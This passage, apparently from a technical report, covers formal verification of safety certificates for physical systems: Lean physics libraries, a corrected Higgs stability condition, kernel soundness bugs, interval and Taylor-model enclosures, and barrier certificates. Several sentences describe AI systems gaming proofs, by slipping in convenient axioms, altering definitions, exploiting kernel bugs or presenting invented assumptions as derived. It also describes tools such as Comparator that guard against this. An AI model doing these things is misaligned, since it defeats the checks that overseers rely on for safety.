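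The theorem also requires functions that a computer can approximate with a known error. It therefore doesn't help when an equation has no solution, as in Painlevé's model of the sliding rod, and a certificate about a fluid must still rule out blow-up.

### Chaos

Chaotic systems are hard to predict for a more ordinary reason: small errors in the starting state grow exponentially. Take two solutions of $dx/dt=F(x)$ that start very close together, and let $\delta(t)$ now stand for the distance between them. In one dimension,

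$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}=F(x+\delta)-F(x)\approx F'(x)\,\delta .$$

If $F'(x)$ has the constant value $\lambda$, the solution is

$$\delta(t)=\delta_0\,e^{\lambda t}.$$

In a chaotic system with several variables, the rate varies from place to place, and $\lambda$ is the long-run average along the direction that grows fastest. The formula holds only while the two solutions are close together.

A standard example is the model of convection that Edward Lorenz published in 1963:

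$$\frac{dx}{dt}=10(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x(28-z)-y,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=xy-\tfrac83z .$$

Here $\lambda$ is about 0.9. By $t=30$, an error grows by a factor of $e^{27}$, or about $5\times10^{11}$, so an initial error of one part in a trillion becomes about one half. Each extra decimal digit of accuracy extends the forecast by only about 2.6 units of time. This limit is much milder than undecidability, because anyone who knows the exact starting state can work out how many digits a forecast needs.

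A safety proof may not need the forecast. It has to show that the state stays inside an acceptable set, and chaotic motion can stay inside a small region forever. For Lorenz's equations, a few lines of algebra are enough. Let $V=x^2+y^2+(z-38)^2$ be the squared distance from the point $(0,0,38)$. Differentiating $V$ and substituting the three equations gives

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=-20x^2-2y^2-\tfrac{16}{3}z(z-38)\;\le\;3081-2V .$$

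On the sphere of radius 40 around that point, $V=1600$, so $dV/dt$ is at most $-119$. The distance is therefore decreasing there, and no solution that starts inside the sphere can leave. The proof covers every starting state in the sphere for all time, although nobody can predict from an ordinary measurement where in the sphere a solution will be at $t=100$.

Proofs about other chaotic systems need a computer to calculate bounds on whole sets of paths. Walawska and Wilczak (2015), in *An implicit algorithm for validated enclosures of the solutions to variational equations*, used such bounds to prove that the Rössler system, another set of three equations, has an attracting set with chaotic motion inside it. *Computing geometric Lorenz attractors with arbitrary precision* (2017) proves that a computer can calculate the attracting set of a closely related family of Lorenz models to any accuracy,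 even though individual paths on it are chaotic.

The approach fails if the chaotic motion visits unacceptable states. Solutions of Lorenz's equations keep switching between positive and negative $x$, so if negative $x$ is dangerous, no proof can show that the system avoids it forever. The system then needs a controller that measures the state and corrects it. If the controller measures once per unit of time, errors grow on average only about 2.5-fold between measurements.

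## Physics already checked by computer, and what the check establishes

The proof about Lorenz's equations takes a few lines on paper, but no kernel can check it until someone formalizes it. Mathematicians have formalized a large part of their subject. Formalized physics is much smaller and consists mainly of textbook models and particle theory. During 2026, AI systems made formal proofs far easier to write, so the hard part is now making sure that the definitions and statements mean what people think they mean.

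### Physlib

The largest physics library in Lean is Physlib, an open-source project that formed when PhysLean, a general physics library, merged with Lean-QuantumInfo, a library about quantum information. Physlib's own description names seven maintainers and divides the code into three parts:

- The core library, also called Physlib, contains results that the maintainers have reviewed carefully. Every definition needs an explanation in terms of physics.
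- PhyslibAlpha accepts large contributions, including AI-generated ones, after a quick look at whether they are mainstream physics, seem reasonable and are in the right place. The maintainers do not promise to repair this code when it breaks.
- QuantumInfo is still a separate body of code with its own conventions.

In early 2026, PhysLean's topics included Maxwell's equations, the harmonic oscillator (a mass on a spring), the standard description of a system at a fixed temperature, a simple model of electrons in a crystal, and the twin paradox of relativity. It also covered Wick's theorem, which physicists use to organize calculations in perturbation theory. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) adds string theory and quantum information. Neither list includes the laws of friction, turbulence and fracture that a certificate for a real machine would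 need.

Physlib is much smaller than Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. *TheoremGraph* (2026) counted 8,205 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) in Physlib in June 2026 and 351,397 in Mathlib, about 43 times as many. The total for Physlib can also mislead, because its parts share little. *Lean Census* (2026), a study of AI-generated Lean code from November, measured the core library and QuantumInfo together and notes that their combined size overstates the size of either.

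Each contributor to Physlib picks a starting point, as the author of a physics paper would, and proves what follows from it, rather than trying to derive all of physics from one set of axioms. For example, *Physics as Code* (2026) built a theorem about possible SU(5) theories of particle physics from general definitions and lemmas that later work can import. Someone can later derive a starting point from a deeper theory, but most of these derivations do not exist yet. Physlib is therefore a collection of separate models with checked consequences. A Level 4 world model would also need proofs that connect the models.

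### An error in a Higgs paper

Even a small library can expose mistakes in published physics. The two-Higgs-doublet model, a popular extension of the Standard Model, adds a second Higgs field. The model is stable if its potential $V$, the energy stored in the two fields, never falls below some fixed number. In 2006, Maniatis and three colleagues published a stability condition that became a standard reference. Tooby-Smith set out to add this condition to Physlib as a routine exercise and found that it is wrong, as reported in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (2026).

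One can describe the values of the two fields by an overall size $K_0\ge0$ and a direction $k$, a vector with three components and length at most 1. The potential is then

$$V = K_0\,J_2(k)+K_0^2\,J_4(k),$$

where $J_2$ and $J_4$ depend on the constants of the model. The 2006 paper took the model to be stable if, for every direction, either $J_4$ is positive, or $J_4$ is zero and $J_2$ is not negative. This does guarantee that $V$ has a lowest value along each direction. But there are infinitely many directions, and their lowest values can fall without limit.

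Tooby-Smith's counterexample has $J_2=k_2$ and $J_4=(1-k_1)^2$. It meets the 2006 condition, because $J_4$ is zero only at $k_1=1$, where $k_2$ has to be zero too. Now take the directions $k=(\cos t,\,-\sin t,\,0)$ for small positive $t$. The lowest value of $V$ along each is

$$-\frac{J_2^2}{4J_4}=-\frac{\sin^2t}{4(1-\cos t)^2}\approx-\frac{1}{t^2}.$$

This falls from about −100 at $t=0.1$ to about −10,000 at $t=0.01$, so $V$ has no lower limit and the model is unstable. Lean has checked the counterexample. The corrected condition requires that $J_4\ge0$ in every direction, and that a single constant $c\ge0$ satisfy $J_2^2\le4c\,J_4$ in every direction where $J_2$ is negative.

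The error in the 2006 argument was to treat "every direction has a lower limit" as if it meant "one lower limit works for every direction". A safety proof could contain the same error. Even if each possible water level has a pump speed that keeps the floor dry, there may be no single speed that works for every level consistent with the sensor reading.

Tooby-Smith expects the error to have little effect on later research, because it matters only on the boundary between stable and unstable models, and many physicists use a simpler test that it does not affect. Tooby-Smith believes it is the first non-trivial error found through formalization in a research-level physics paper. The paper was one of the first at that level that anyone tried to formalize, and Tooby-Smith picked it because it seemed likely to be correct. One case is too few to estimate an error rate, but it is a reason to check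 published physics before relying on it.

The generalized quantum Stein's lemma concerns how reliably an experimenter can tell certain quantum states apart. Physicists already knew that its original proof had a gap when *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025) checked a corrected proof. Krippendorf and colleagues report that the formalization revealed further small imprecisions.

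### Other proof assistants and free quantum fields

Researchers have also formalized physics in Isabelle, mostly on a smaller scale. In 2014, Mike Stannett and István Németi used it to prove, from a short list of axioms for special relativity, that no observer moving at constant velocity can travel faster than light. Others have used it to verify the Monte Carlo method under stated assumptions, with a bound on the chance of an error. Isabelle's verified solvers for differential equations are probably more useful for machines. In Rocq, another proof assistant, researchers have verified an implementation of Shor's algorithm, which lets a quantum computer factor large numbers.

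Quantum field theory is harder to formalize, because even a theory without interactions requires probability distributions over infinitely many dimensions. In *Formalization of QFT*, Michael Douglas and three colleagues constructed the simplest four-dimensional case, a single field whose particles have mass but do not interact, and proved in Lean that it satisfies a variant of the Osterwalder–Schrader axioms.

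The first release from Douglas's group assumed three mathematical results that Lean's libraries lacked. One was Minlos' theorem, which gives conditions under which a probability distribution exists on a space of fields. The group and other contributors later proved these results or found ways to avoid them, and the project's own theorem now depends only on Lean and Mathlib. The physics was decades old and free of the difficulties that interactions cause, but the project showed that people can start a formal proof from assumptions and remove them later.

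### Writing down what physicists assume

Many important results in physics have no proof to formalize. In 1994, Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten found an exact description of the low-energy behaviour of a version of Yang–Mills theory with extra symmetry between force and matter particles. Independent calculations agree with it, and physicists regard it as certain. But nobody has mathematically constructed the theory it describes, and OpenAI's existence proof for pure Yang–Mills theory doesn't cover this version.

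Douglas (2026), in *Axioms for physical reasoning*, formalized the argument anyway, by writing down what physicists assume and proving the rest. The project keeps three things apart:

- A dictionary defines each physical term as a mathematical object. The strength of the interaction, for example, is a ratio of two integrals.
- Eight physical postulates, numbered H0 to H7, state what physicists assume about the theory. According to H2, for example, the low-energy description breaks down only where some charged particle becomes massless.
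- A few mathematical axioms stand in for classical theorems that nobody has yet proved in Lean. They contain no physical terms.

From these assumptions, Lean can check that the solution exists and is unique, up to a relabelling of electric and magnetic charges. Douglas treats the original case, with matrices of size 2, in full and leaves larger matrices for later. Outside reviewers and a separate numerical calculation provide evidence for the assumptions. The assumptions also need careful wording. Douglas notes that H6, which describes the theory when the interaction is weak, would be an empty condition without a restriction on how certain coefficients depend on the energy scale.

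This practice works around missing derivations, and it suits AI-written arguments especially well. Douglas observes that AI systems doing physics typically err by inventing an assumption and presenting it as derived. Readers can easily miss such an assumption in a long informal derivation. In Lean, a proof can use only what is in the theorem's statement, the definitions and the declared axioms, so any extra assumption has to appear in one of those places, where people can read it.

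The tank certificate can use the same method. Here is a version without the pump's failure probability:

```lean
theorem tank_safe (level : ℝ → ℝ)
    (start : 7.9 ≤ level 0 ∧ level 0 ≤ 8.1)
    (draining : ∀ t : ℝ, 0 ≤ t → t ≤ 1 → level t ≤ level 0) :
    ∀ t : ℝ, 0 ≤ t → t ≤ 1 → level t < 10 := by
  intro t h0 h1
  linarith [start.2, draining t h0 h1]
```

The assumption `start` is the sensor reading, and `draining` is the physical assumption that the level never rises above its starting value during the next hour. The last two lines prove from these assumptions that the level stays below 10 for that hour. Nobody has derived `draining` from the motion of molecules, but anyone who reads the theorem can see that the conclusion depends on it.

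Lean also has an `axiom` command, which would let every later proof use `draining` without restating it. Krippendorf and colleagues advise against using it for physics, because a contradiction between two axioms would undermine every later proof, including those about unrelated machines. Douglas likewise states physical postulates as conditions in the theorems that use them and reserves axioms for mathematics. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms behind a theorem but not its conditions, so a reader has to check both.

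Conditions can contradict each other too, but this affects only the theorems that contain them. Suppose someone types 79 instead of 7.9 in `start`. No level is both at least 79 and at most 8.1, so the theorem is vacuously true, even for a tank with a broken pump. Proving that at least one example satisfies all the conditions guards against this. A constant level of 8 metres satisfies the conditions of the correct tank theorem. With the typing error, no example would.

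### What AI has made cheaper

A year ago, AI systems were fairly poor at formal physics. In *Lean4Physics*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested them on 200 theorem statements from university textbooks and physics competitions. In the paper's first version (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 proved 35 percent of the statements, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model specialized in formal proofs, proved 16 percent. Giving the models a library of physical units and basic theorems improved their results by 11.9 percent on average. (This library, PhysLib, is unrelated to the community's Physlib.) These scores date from late 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

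*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from physicists. A typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of less than three dollars per problem, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without web access, Astra solved 46. The one problem Astra always missed was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, describes it as something of a trick question.

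Astra at first seemed to have missed several more. When the organizers asked it to compare its work with the experts' solutions, it pointed out subtle errors in those solutions, which the experts then corrected. Andreas Karch, who had written one of the faulty solutions, now runs one of his old papers through Astra every day and told Kagan-Kans that it comments on nearly every one.

The agents did not produce formal proofs, and Chandra and colleagues graded only their final numbers, so a correct answer could have come from a faulty argument. They also ran each agent only once, which makes small differences between scores unreliable. An error rate of 2 percent, though very good for a research assistant, is 200 times the failure probability that the tank's owners agreed to tolerate, so a safety plan would still need formal proofs.

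AI systems can now write very long proofs too. In September 2026, Anthropic released a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which built in part on a project that people had begun. By comparison, Mathlib took roughly eight years to reach 2 million lines, in October 2025, according to van Doorn's *2 million* (2025), a post on the Lean community's forum. Formalizing physics has also become cheaper, on a smaller scale. *FormalScience* (Meadows, Zhang and Freitas, 2026) describes a system that helps a physicist with little experience of Lean turn written solutions into formal ones. One expert used it to formalize 200 university-level problems in a month for about 50 dollars, the paper reports, with models that are now a year old.

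So labour is no longer the main obstacle to writing proofs, but it still limits how quickly people can check definitions. An AI system can try a proof, read Lean's error messages and try again until the kernel accepts it. It has no comparable way to check whether a definition of pressure or temperature is the right one. Krippendorf and colleagues find that AI systems are much weaker at choosing definitions and organizing libraries than at proving theorems, and that the time an author saves often becomes extra work for reviewers. Mathlib now has paid reviewers, but Physlib has none. Tooby-Smith founded Physlib and so has an interest in this argument, but the experience with OpenAI's mathematics also supports it.

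AI systems can also review definitions, and Tau Ceti, a library of AI-written mathematics in Lean, already relies on AI reviewers for this. But people then have to trust the reviewer, and if it resembles the system they want to restrain, the two may make the same mistakes.

### What a successful check leaves open

When a company announces that Lean has checked a theorem, readers still have to ask what was proved and how. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog founded by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives tests for finding out, especially for AI-generated code.

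**Does the formal statement match the intended one?** The post gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem as an example:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a,b,c,n \text{ with } n\ge3:\quad a^n+b^n\ne c^n.$$

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but no genuine proof of it will compile. Such a mistake does little harm, because the missing proof reveals it. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. OpenAI's first formal theorem about Yang–Mills theory had this flaw, and its proof passed Lean's check.

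A different mismatch occurs in OpenAI's October release of mathematics. About 290 of its theorems came with Lean code, and in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but anyone who assumed that Lean code meant the main theorem had been checked would be wrong about one time in eight.

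Reading the statement of a theorem can be a large job. Axiom, an AI company, recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, and about 5,600 of those lines contain definitions that a reader would have to check. According to Xena's post, nobody is known to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof went through, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. A completed proof is weaker evidence that a safety theorem's definitions are right, because many wrong definitions would make the theorem easier to prove.

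Someone other than the proof's author has to check that the code compiles. When Anthropic asked the post's author to examine the Fermat proof, the author's computer ran out of memory, and the proof compiled only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Few outsiders have such a machine, and a verifier that needs one would probably not approve a robot's next movement in time.

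An AI system could make a theorem easier to prove by adding a convenient axiom or quietly changing a definition. Lean's developers offer a tool called Comparator to prevent both. A person writes the statement in one file, and the AI system writes its proof in another. Comparator builds each file in an isolated environment and checks that the statement and all the definitions it uses are identical in both. It then checks that the proof uses only axioms from an approved list, and runs the proof through Lean's kernel again. It can also run nanoda, an independent kernel. Comparator can't detect whether the person's file contains the wrong statement.

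Lean's kernel can have bugs that let it accept false proofs, and its developers fixed several in the summer of 2026. On 22 July, they fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). That bug did not affect Comparator, but the one behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture did, according to Lean's release notes of 28 July. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the false proof had been public for three days before anyone identified the bug, though the developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

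In August, Lean's developers fixed another bug, which nanoda shared. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so the kernel has to stop people from extracting ordinary data from a proof. Otherwise someone could hide the number 0 in one proof and 1 in another, extract both, and conclude that 0 equals 1. In certain cases, the kernel failed to identify a proposition as one and skipped this safeguard, and both kernels accepted the same false proof. A second kernel therefore adds less protection if its programmers have overlooked the same case.

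Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more of this because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels", as Openwall (2026) quotes him. If a bug turns up, mathematicians can fix it and check Fermat's Last Theorem again, but an AI system may already have acted on a faulty safety certificate. A cautious verifier could run three or four kernels written by different people and refuse any action on which the kernels disagree. This is practical today, since Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that proofs can be exported for separate checking, even on a different machine.

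### When the definitions describe something physical

A formal definition in mathematics has to match other definitions, and one in physics also has to match something that people can measure. Krippendorf and colleagues illustrate this with the kinetic energy of a particle, $\tfrac12mv^2$, and a Lean proof that it is never negative. If someone writes $\tfrac14mv^2$ by mistake, the theorem is still true and Lean's kernel accepts nearly the same proof. But a robot arm whose energy limit relies on that definition could then have twice as much kinetic energy as its designers intended.

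One remedy is to prove further facts that only the right definition would satisfy. For example, kinetic energy should increase at a rate equal to force times velocity. The rate for $\tfrac12mv^2$ is $mv\,dv/dt$, which equals force times velocity, but the rate for $\tfrac14mv^2$ is half that, so the proof fails and reveals the mistake. Krippendorf and colleagues compare such facts to the tests that programmers write for their code. The facts must not be true by definition. If someone defines force as mass times acceleration and then proves Newton's second law, the theorem only restates the definition and doesn't test it.

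Meadows and colleagues use the term "semantic drift" for a formal statement that departs from the physics it was meant to express. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a way to catch some of it. The system first separates each problem into physical laws, given values and the claim to prove. A reviewer then compares the Lean statement with the original problem and rejects the statement if it omits a law, is trivially true, or assumes the answer. Nobody can change the statement once it passes, so the AI system that writes the proof cannot make its task easier by altering what it has to prove.

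**Units.** In the tank theorem, `level` returns a plain real number, and nothing in the code indicates that 10 means ten metres or 1 means one hour. If the pump's controller reads the command "3" as cubic metres per minute instead of per second, the pump removes only 0.05 cubic metres per second while up to 3 flow in. The assumption `draining` is then false and the tank fills up, even though the proof is valid. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program reported the effect of its thrusters in pound-force seconds and another read the numbers as newton-seconds, which differ by a factor of about 4.5.

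A proof assistant can prevent many such errors by attaching a unit to each quantity and rejecting any attempt to add metres to seconds. Simon Foster and Burkhart Wolff published a system of this kind for Isabelle in 2020, and Li and colleagues built their Lean library around one. Different quantities can share a unit, though. Torque and energy are both measured in newton-metres, so this check would not catch a statement that confuses them.

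**Signs and conventions.** About half of the textbooks on relativity define the square of a particle's momentum so that it equals $m^2$, and the others so that it equals $-m^2$ (in units where the speed of light is 1). Either convention works, but combining a lemma from one with a lemma from the other gives wrong results. Experts often don't state such choices. Chandra and colleagues discovered after their tests that two of their 50 problems did not fully specify the conventions, so they had to accept more than one answer. In Lean, a library can fix one convention and prove how to convert from the other, but somebody has to identify which one a paper used.

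The same problem can arise when sensor readings are used in the model. Many level gauges hang above a tank and use radar to measure the distance down to the water. If a tank overflows at 10 metres and the gauge is at the height of the brim, it shows 8 when the water is 2 metres deep and close to 0 when the water is about to spill. If an engineer feeds these readings directly into the tank theorem as `level`, the units are right and every proof compiles, but a nearly full tank appears to be far below the limit of 10. An engineer can find this mistake by filling the tank to a known depth and comparing that depth with the reading.

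## Computed error bounds and deliberately cautious models

Even a correctly installed gauge is off by a few centimetres, so the tank certificate covers every starting level from 7.9 to 8.1 metres. Engineers can treat a law of motion the same way. They write down a range of laws wide enough to contain the true one, instead of deriving it from fundamental physics, and prove that the system is safe under every law in the range. This is the main way around the missing derivations. It requires measurements to show that the range is wide enough, and a computation that never underestimates how far the system can go.

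### Laws with a margin

A differential equation gives one rate of change for each state. A differential inclusion allows a range of rates:

$$x' \in f(x) + [-\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon].$$

Here $x'$ is short for $dx/dt$, $f$ is the engineer's best formula, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error it can have. The error may vary over time in any way within the band, so one number can cover wind, wear and neglected physics together. The tank already has a model of this kind. Its outflow exceeds its inflow by between 0 and 1 cubic metres per second, so with a base of $S$ square metres its level changes at a rate in $[-1/S,\,0]$.

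The cost of a wide band depends on the system. If $f$ satisfies a Lipschitz condition with constant $L$, then a solution of the inclusion and a solution of $y'=f(y)$ with the same starting state can differ by at most

$$|x(t)-y(t)| \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\frac{e^{Lt}-1}{L}.$$

With $L=1$ per second and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 0.017 after one second and 220 after ten. But the formula gives the bound for the worst-case $f$. For $f(x)=-x$, which always pulls the state back towards zero, the difference never exceeds 0.01.

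*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual friendly competition between programs that prove safety for nonlinear systems. In one problem, a car has to follow a planned path without hitting anything. The model tracks the car's steering angle, heading, speed and two coordinates, and unknown disturbances can change its acceleration by up to 0.3 metres per second squared at any moment. Three programs that compute enclosures proved that the car avoids a collision, each taking between two and a half and six minutes. But one of them, JuliaReach, does not support disturbances that vary over time, so its developers treated them as unknown constants, and its proof covers only constant disturbances such as a steady headwind, not gusts.

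### Interval arithmetic

To prove safety for every law in the range, a program has to calculate with sets instead of single numbers. The simplest sets are intervals:

$$[a,b]+[c,d]=[a+c,\;b+d],\qquad [a,b]-[c,d]=[a-d,\;b-c].$$

The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints, so $[1,2]\cdot[-3,4]=[-6,8]$. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the program rounds every lower endpoint down and every upper endpoint up, which ensures that the true answer always lies inside the computed interval. With three decimals, 1/3 becomes $[0.333,\,0.334]$.

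The result can be much too wide, though. If $x$ lies in $[0,1]$, interval arithmetic gives $[-1,1]$ for $x-x$, because it treats the two copies of $x$ as unrelated. A related problem, the wrapping effect, is worse for differential equations. Suppose a point starts somewhere in a small square and circles the origin. The square of possible positions turns as it moves. An interval program can store only upright boxes, so at each step it draws an upright box around the turned one. A step through a small angle $\theta$ widens the box by a factor of about $1+\theta$, and a full circle of such steps widens it by a factor of about $e^{2\pi}$, or 535. An uncertainty of one centimetre grows to more than five metres, even though every point is back where it started.

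### Taylor models

A Taylor model reduces this problem by tracking how the current state depends on the starting state. Iraky and Sogokon (2026) explain in *TERA* that boxes and similar sets lose this dependence. The model consists of a polynomial $r(z,t)$ in the starting state $z$ and the time $t$, plus an interval $I$ that contains the remaining error. For the circular motion, the polynomial describes the rotation almost exactly, and only the tiny remainder is enclosed in a box.

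Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, work through an example with $x'=x^2$, the equation whose solutions blow up. The starting value $z$ is between 1 and 5/4, and the goal is to enclose $x$ until $t=1/8$. Their candidate is

$$r(z,t)=z+z^2t,\qquad I=\left[-\tfrac18,\;\tfrac18\right].$$

The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the solution has stayed within 1/8 of $r$ so far, and write $x=r+e$. Then $x^2=r^2+2re+e^2$.
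2. Since $r$ is between 1 and 3/2, interval arithmetic puts $2re+e^2$ in $[-3/8,\;25/64]$.
3. Integrating $x'=x^2$ with these bounds gives $x-r = z^3t^2+\tfrac13z^4t^3$ plus an error in $t\cdot[-3/8,\;25/64]$.
4. For every allowed $z$ and $t$, this lies between $-0.047$ and $0.082$.

To leave the band of values within 1/8 of $r$, the solution would have to touch its edge. While the solution is in the band, it stays within 0.082 of $r$, so it never reaches the edge. Because the band is bounded, the solution also cannot blow up before $t=1/8$. The true solution, $z/(1-zt)$, differs from $r$ by at most 0.036, so the bound of 0.082 is cautious, but not excessively so.

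To cover longer times, the program starts each step from the set where the last one ended. Taylor models can do much better than plain intervals. On Lorenz's chaotic equations, starting from a box 0.02 wide, a Taylor-model program got past $t=5$, while an older program broke down at about $t=1.5$. *Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025) mentions successful uses ranging from solar system dynamics to particle beam physics.

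These programs are complicated, and a bug can make a "guaranteed" bound false. Qian and Platzer therefore wrote a checker in Lean that verifies each step of a finished enclosure, whichever program produced it. They extracted 17 certificates from three well-known programs. The checker accepted all eight from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow\* and JuliaReach.

A rejected certificate means that the argument for an enclosure fails, though the enclosure itself may still be correct. But the rejections led Qian and Platzer to some enclosures that are wrong. On $x'=x^2$, Flow\* reported an upper bound that the true solution exceeds by about $1.3\times10^{-7}$, and it declared the system safe for a limit that the solution exceeds. A solver that JuliaReach uses gave a bound that was too low by about $1.8\times10^{-6}$. Any sensible safety margin is larger than these errors, but nothing guarantees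 that such bugs cause only small errors.

The largest certificate took up 767 megabytes, and the Lean checker needed half an hour to verify it. The checker gets this speed by running as a compiled program, so people have to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Qian and Platzer also built a version inside KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems with a small kernel. The Lean checker verified one certificate of 10,001 steps in 103 seconds. The KeYmaera X version took under eight minutes to verify 10 of those steps, and at that rate it would need more than five days for the whole certificate.

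### The Lorenz attractor

Mathematicians can use enclosures to prove precise facts about chaotic systems, where prediction is hardest. Simulations of Lorenz's equations suggest that solutions settle onto a butterfly-shaped set, the Lorenz attractor, and that nearby solutions on it separate quickly. For decades nobody could prove this, and in 1998 Stephen Smale included the question in a list of 18 problems for the next century. Tucker (2002) solved it using interval arithmetic in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*.

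As Immler (2018) explains in *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor*, Tucker placed a square across the flow, at height $z=27$, and looked only at where solutions cross it. He divided a region $N$ of the square into many small rectangles. His program encloses all the solutions that start in each rectangle and follows them until they cross the square again. They all land inside $N$, so solutions that start in $N$ keep returning to it. The program also encloses the derivative of this return map, which measures how a small difference between two solutions changes. It proves that differences in certain directions keep growing, which makes the motion chaotic.

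Some solutions approach the origin and take infinitely long to get there, so a program that steps forward in time would never finish. Tucker stopped the computation at a small cube around the origin and worked out by hand how solutions pass through it. More than half of his thesis is about that cube.

Tucker found and fixed some bugs in the original C++ programs. Immler removed the need to trust those programs by writing a new solver and proving it correct in Isabelle. The new solver confirmed all of Tucker's numerical bounds in 132 hours of processor time, compared with about 30 for the C++ version. The formal proof still assumes Tucker's analysis of the cube, which fills more than 24 pages of the article, and Immler did not formalize the final step from the numerical bounds to chaos. Most of the work is reusable, since less than a tenth of the code is specific to Lorenz's equations. *Certified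 Qualitative Analysis of the SIR ODE and Reusable Scalar Lemmas* (2026) uses the same Isabelle library for a model of epidemics, and reports that others have extended the library to further results about dynamical systems.

*A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* also proves that the attractor survives small changes in the coefficients of the equations. A certificate needs this kind of robustness, because nobody knows the coefficients of a real system exactly.

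### Barrier certificates

An enclosure follows the system through time, so it covers only a limited period. A barrier certificate can cover all time without solving the equations. For a system $x'=f(x)+w$, where the disturbance $w$ can be anything up to size $\varepsilon$, it is a smooth function $B$ that meets three conditions:

- $B(x)\le0$ for every possible starting state.
- $B(x)>0$ for every unacceptable state.
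- Wherever $B(x)=0$, $\;\nabla B(x)\cdot(f(x)+w)<0$ for every allowed $w$.

The expression in the last condition is the rate at which $B$ changes as the system moves. The system can reach an unacceptable state only if $B$ rises through zero, which it cannot do because it is always falling there.

The earlier argument that solutions of Lorenz's equations stay inside a sphere of radius 40 was a barrier certificate, with $B=V-1600$. The argument still works if the equations are slightly wrong. On the sphere, $V$ changes at a rate of at most $-119$. A disturbance of size $|w|$ can add at most $2\cdot40\cdot|w|$ to that rate, so $V$ still falls as long as $|w|$ is less than about 1.48. If measurements show that the error in Lorenz's formulas always stays below that, the real system stays inside the sphere forever, whatever causes the error.

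Finding $B$ is difficult. When $f$ is a polynomial, a computer can search for a polynomial $B$ for which each condition reduces to a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks as $B$. Usually a separate program must then verify the network, and training starts again if verification fails. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) combines training and verification by training on whole sets of states instead of samples. The training error reaches zero only if all the conditions hold everywhere, so a network with zero error needs no further check.

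### A braking car in differential dynamic logic

A car travels at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle. Its controller decides once per control cycle of length $T$ whether to accelerate, at up to $A$, or to brake, at a rate of at least $b$. If it accelerates, it cannot brake until the next cycle. How far away must the obstacle be for acceleration to be safe?

In the worst case, the car accelerates at $A$ for the full cycle and then brakes at only $b$. During the cycle it covers $vT+\tfrac12AT^2$ and reaches the speed $v+AT$. A car that brakes at a constant rate $b$ from speed $u$ stops after $u/b$ seconds at an average speed of $u/2$, so it covers $u^2/(2b)$. The total distance is

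$$D = vT+\tfrac12AT^2+\frac{(v+AT)^2}{2b} = \frac{v^2+(A+b)(AT^2+2Tv)}{2b}.$$

For $v=20$ metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), $A=2$ metres per second squared and $T=0.1$ seconds, this gives:

| Braking the car can rely on, $b$ (m/s²) | Distance needed, $D$ (m) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 36 |
| 4 | 53 |
| 1.5 | 138 |

A proof also has to cover what happens over many cycles, in which the controller may choose differently each time. Differential dynamic logic, the logic behind KeYmaera X, can express this. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains its central formula, $[\alpha]P$, which means that $P$ is true in every state that the hybrid system $\alpha$ can reach. If the car is at position $x$ and the obstacle at $m$, the system is

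$$\alpha=\Big(\big((?\,m-x\ge D;\;\,a:=A)\;\cup\;a:=-b\big);\;\,t:=0;\;\,\{x'=v,\;v'=a,\;t'=1\;\,\&\;\,v\ge0\wedge t\le T\}\Big)^{*}$$

The question mark denotes a test, so the controller may set the acceleration $a$ to $A$ only if the distance is at least $D$. The symbol $\cup$ denotes a free choice, and braking is always allowed. The car then moves for at most $T$ seconds, without rolling backwards. The star means the whole cycle can repeat any number of times. The theorem to prove is $[\alpha]\,(x\le m)$.

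The proof uses a condition that stays true from cycle to cycle, namely that the car could still stop in time:

$$v^2\le 2b\,(m-x).$$

If this holds, then $m-x$ cannot be negative, so the car has not hit the obstacle. It has to hold at the start, and each choice preserves it:

- While the car brakes, $v^2+2bx$ changes at the rate $2v(-b)+2bv=0$, so the condition remains true. If the brakes are stronger than $b$, the rate is negative, which is even better.
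- While the car accelerates, the test guarantees that the condition still holds at the end of the cycle, because that is how $D$ was worked out. If the cycle ends early, the car needs less distance.

The braking step uses a rule called a differential invariant, which resembles a barrier certificate. The rule depends only on the rate of change, so it doesn't require solving the equations of motion.

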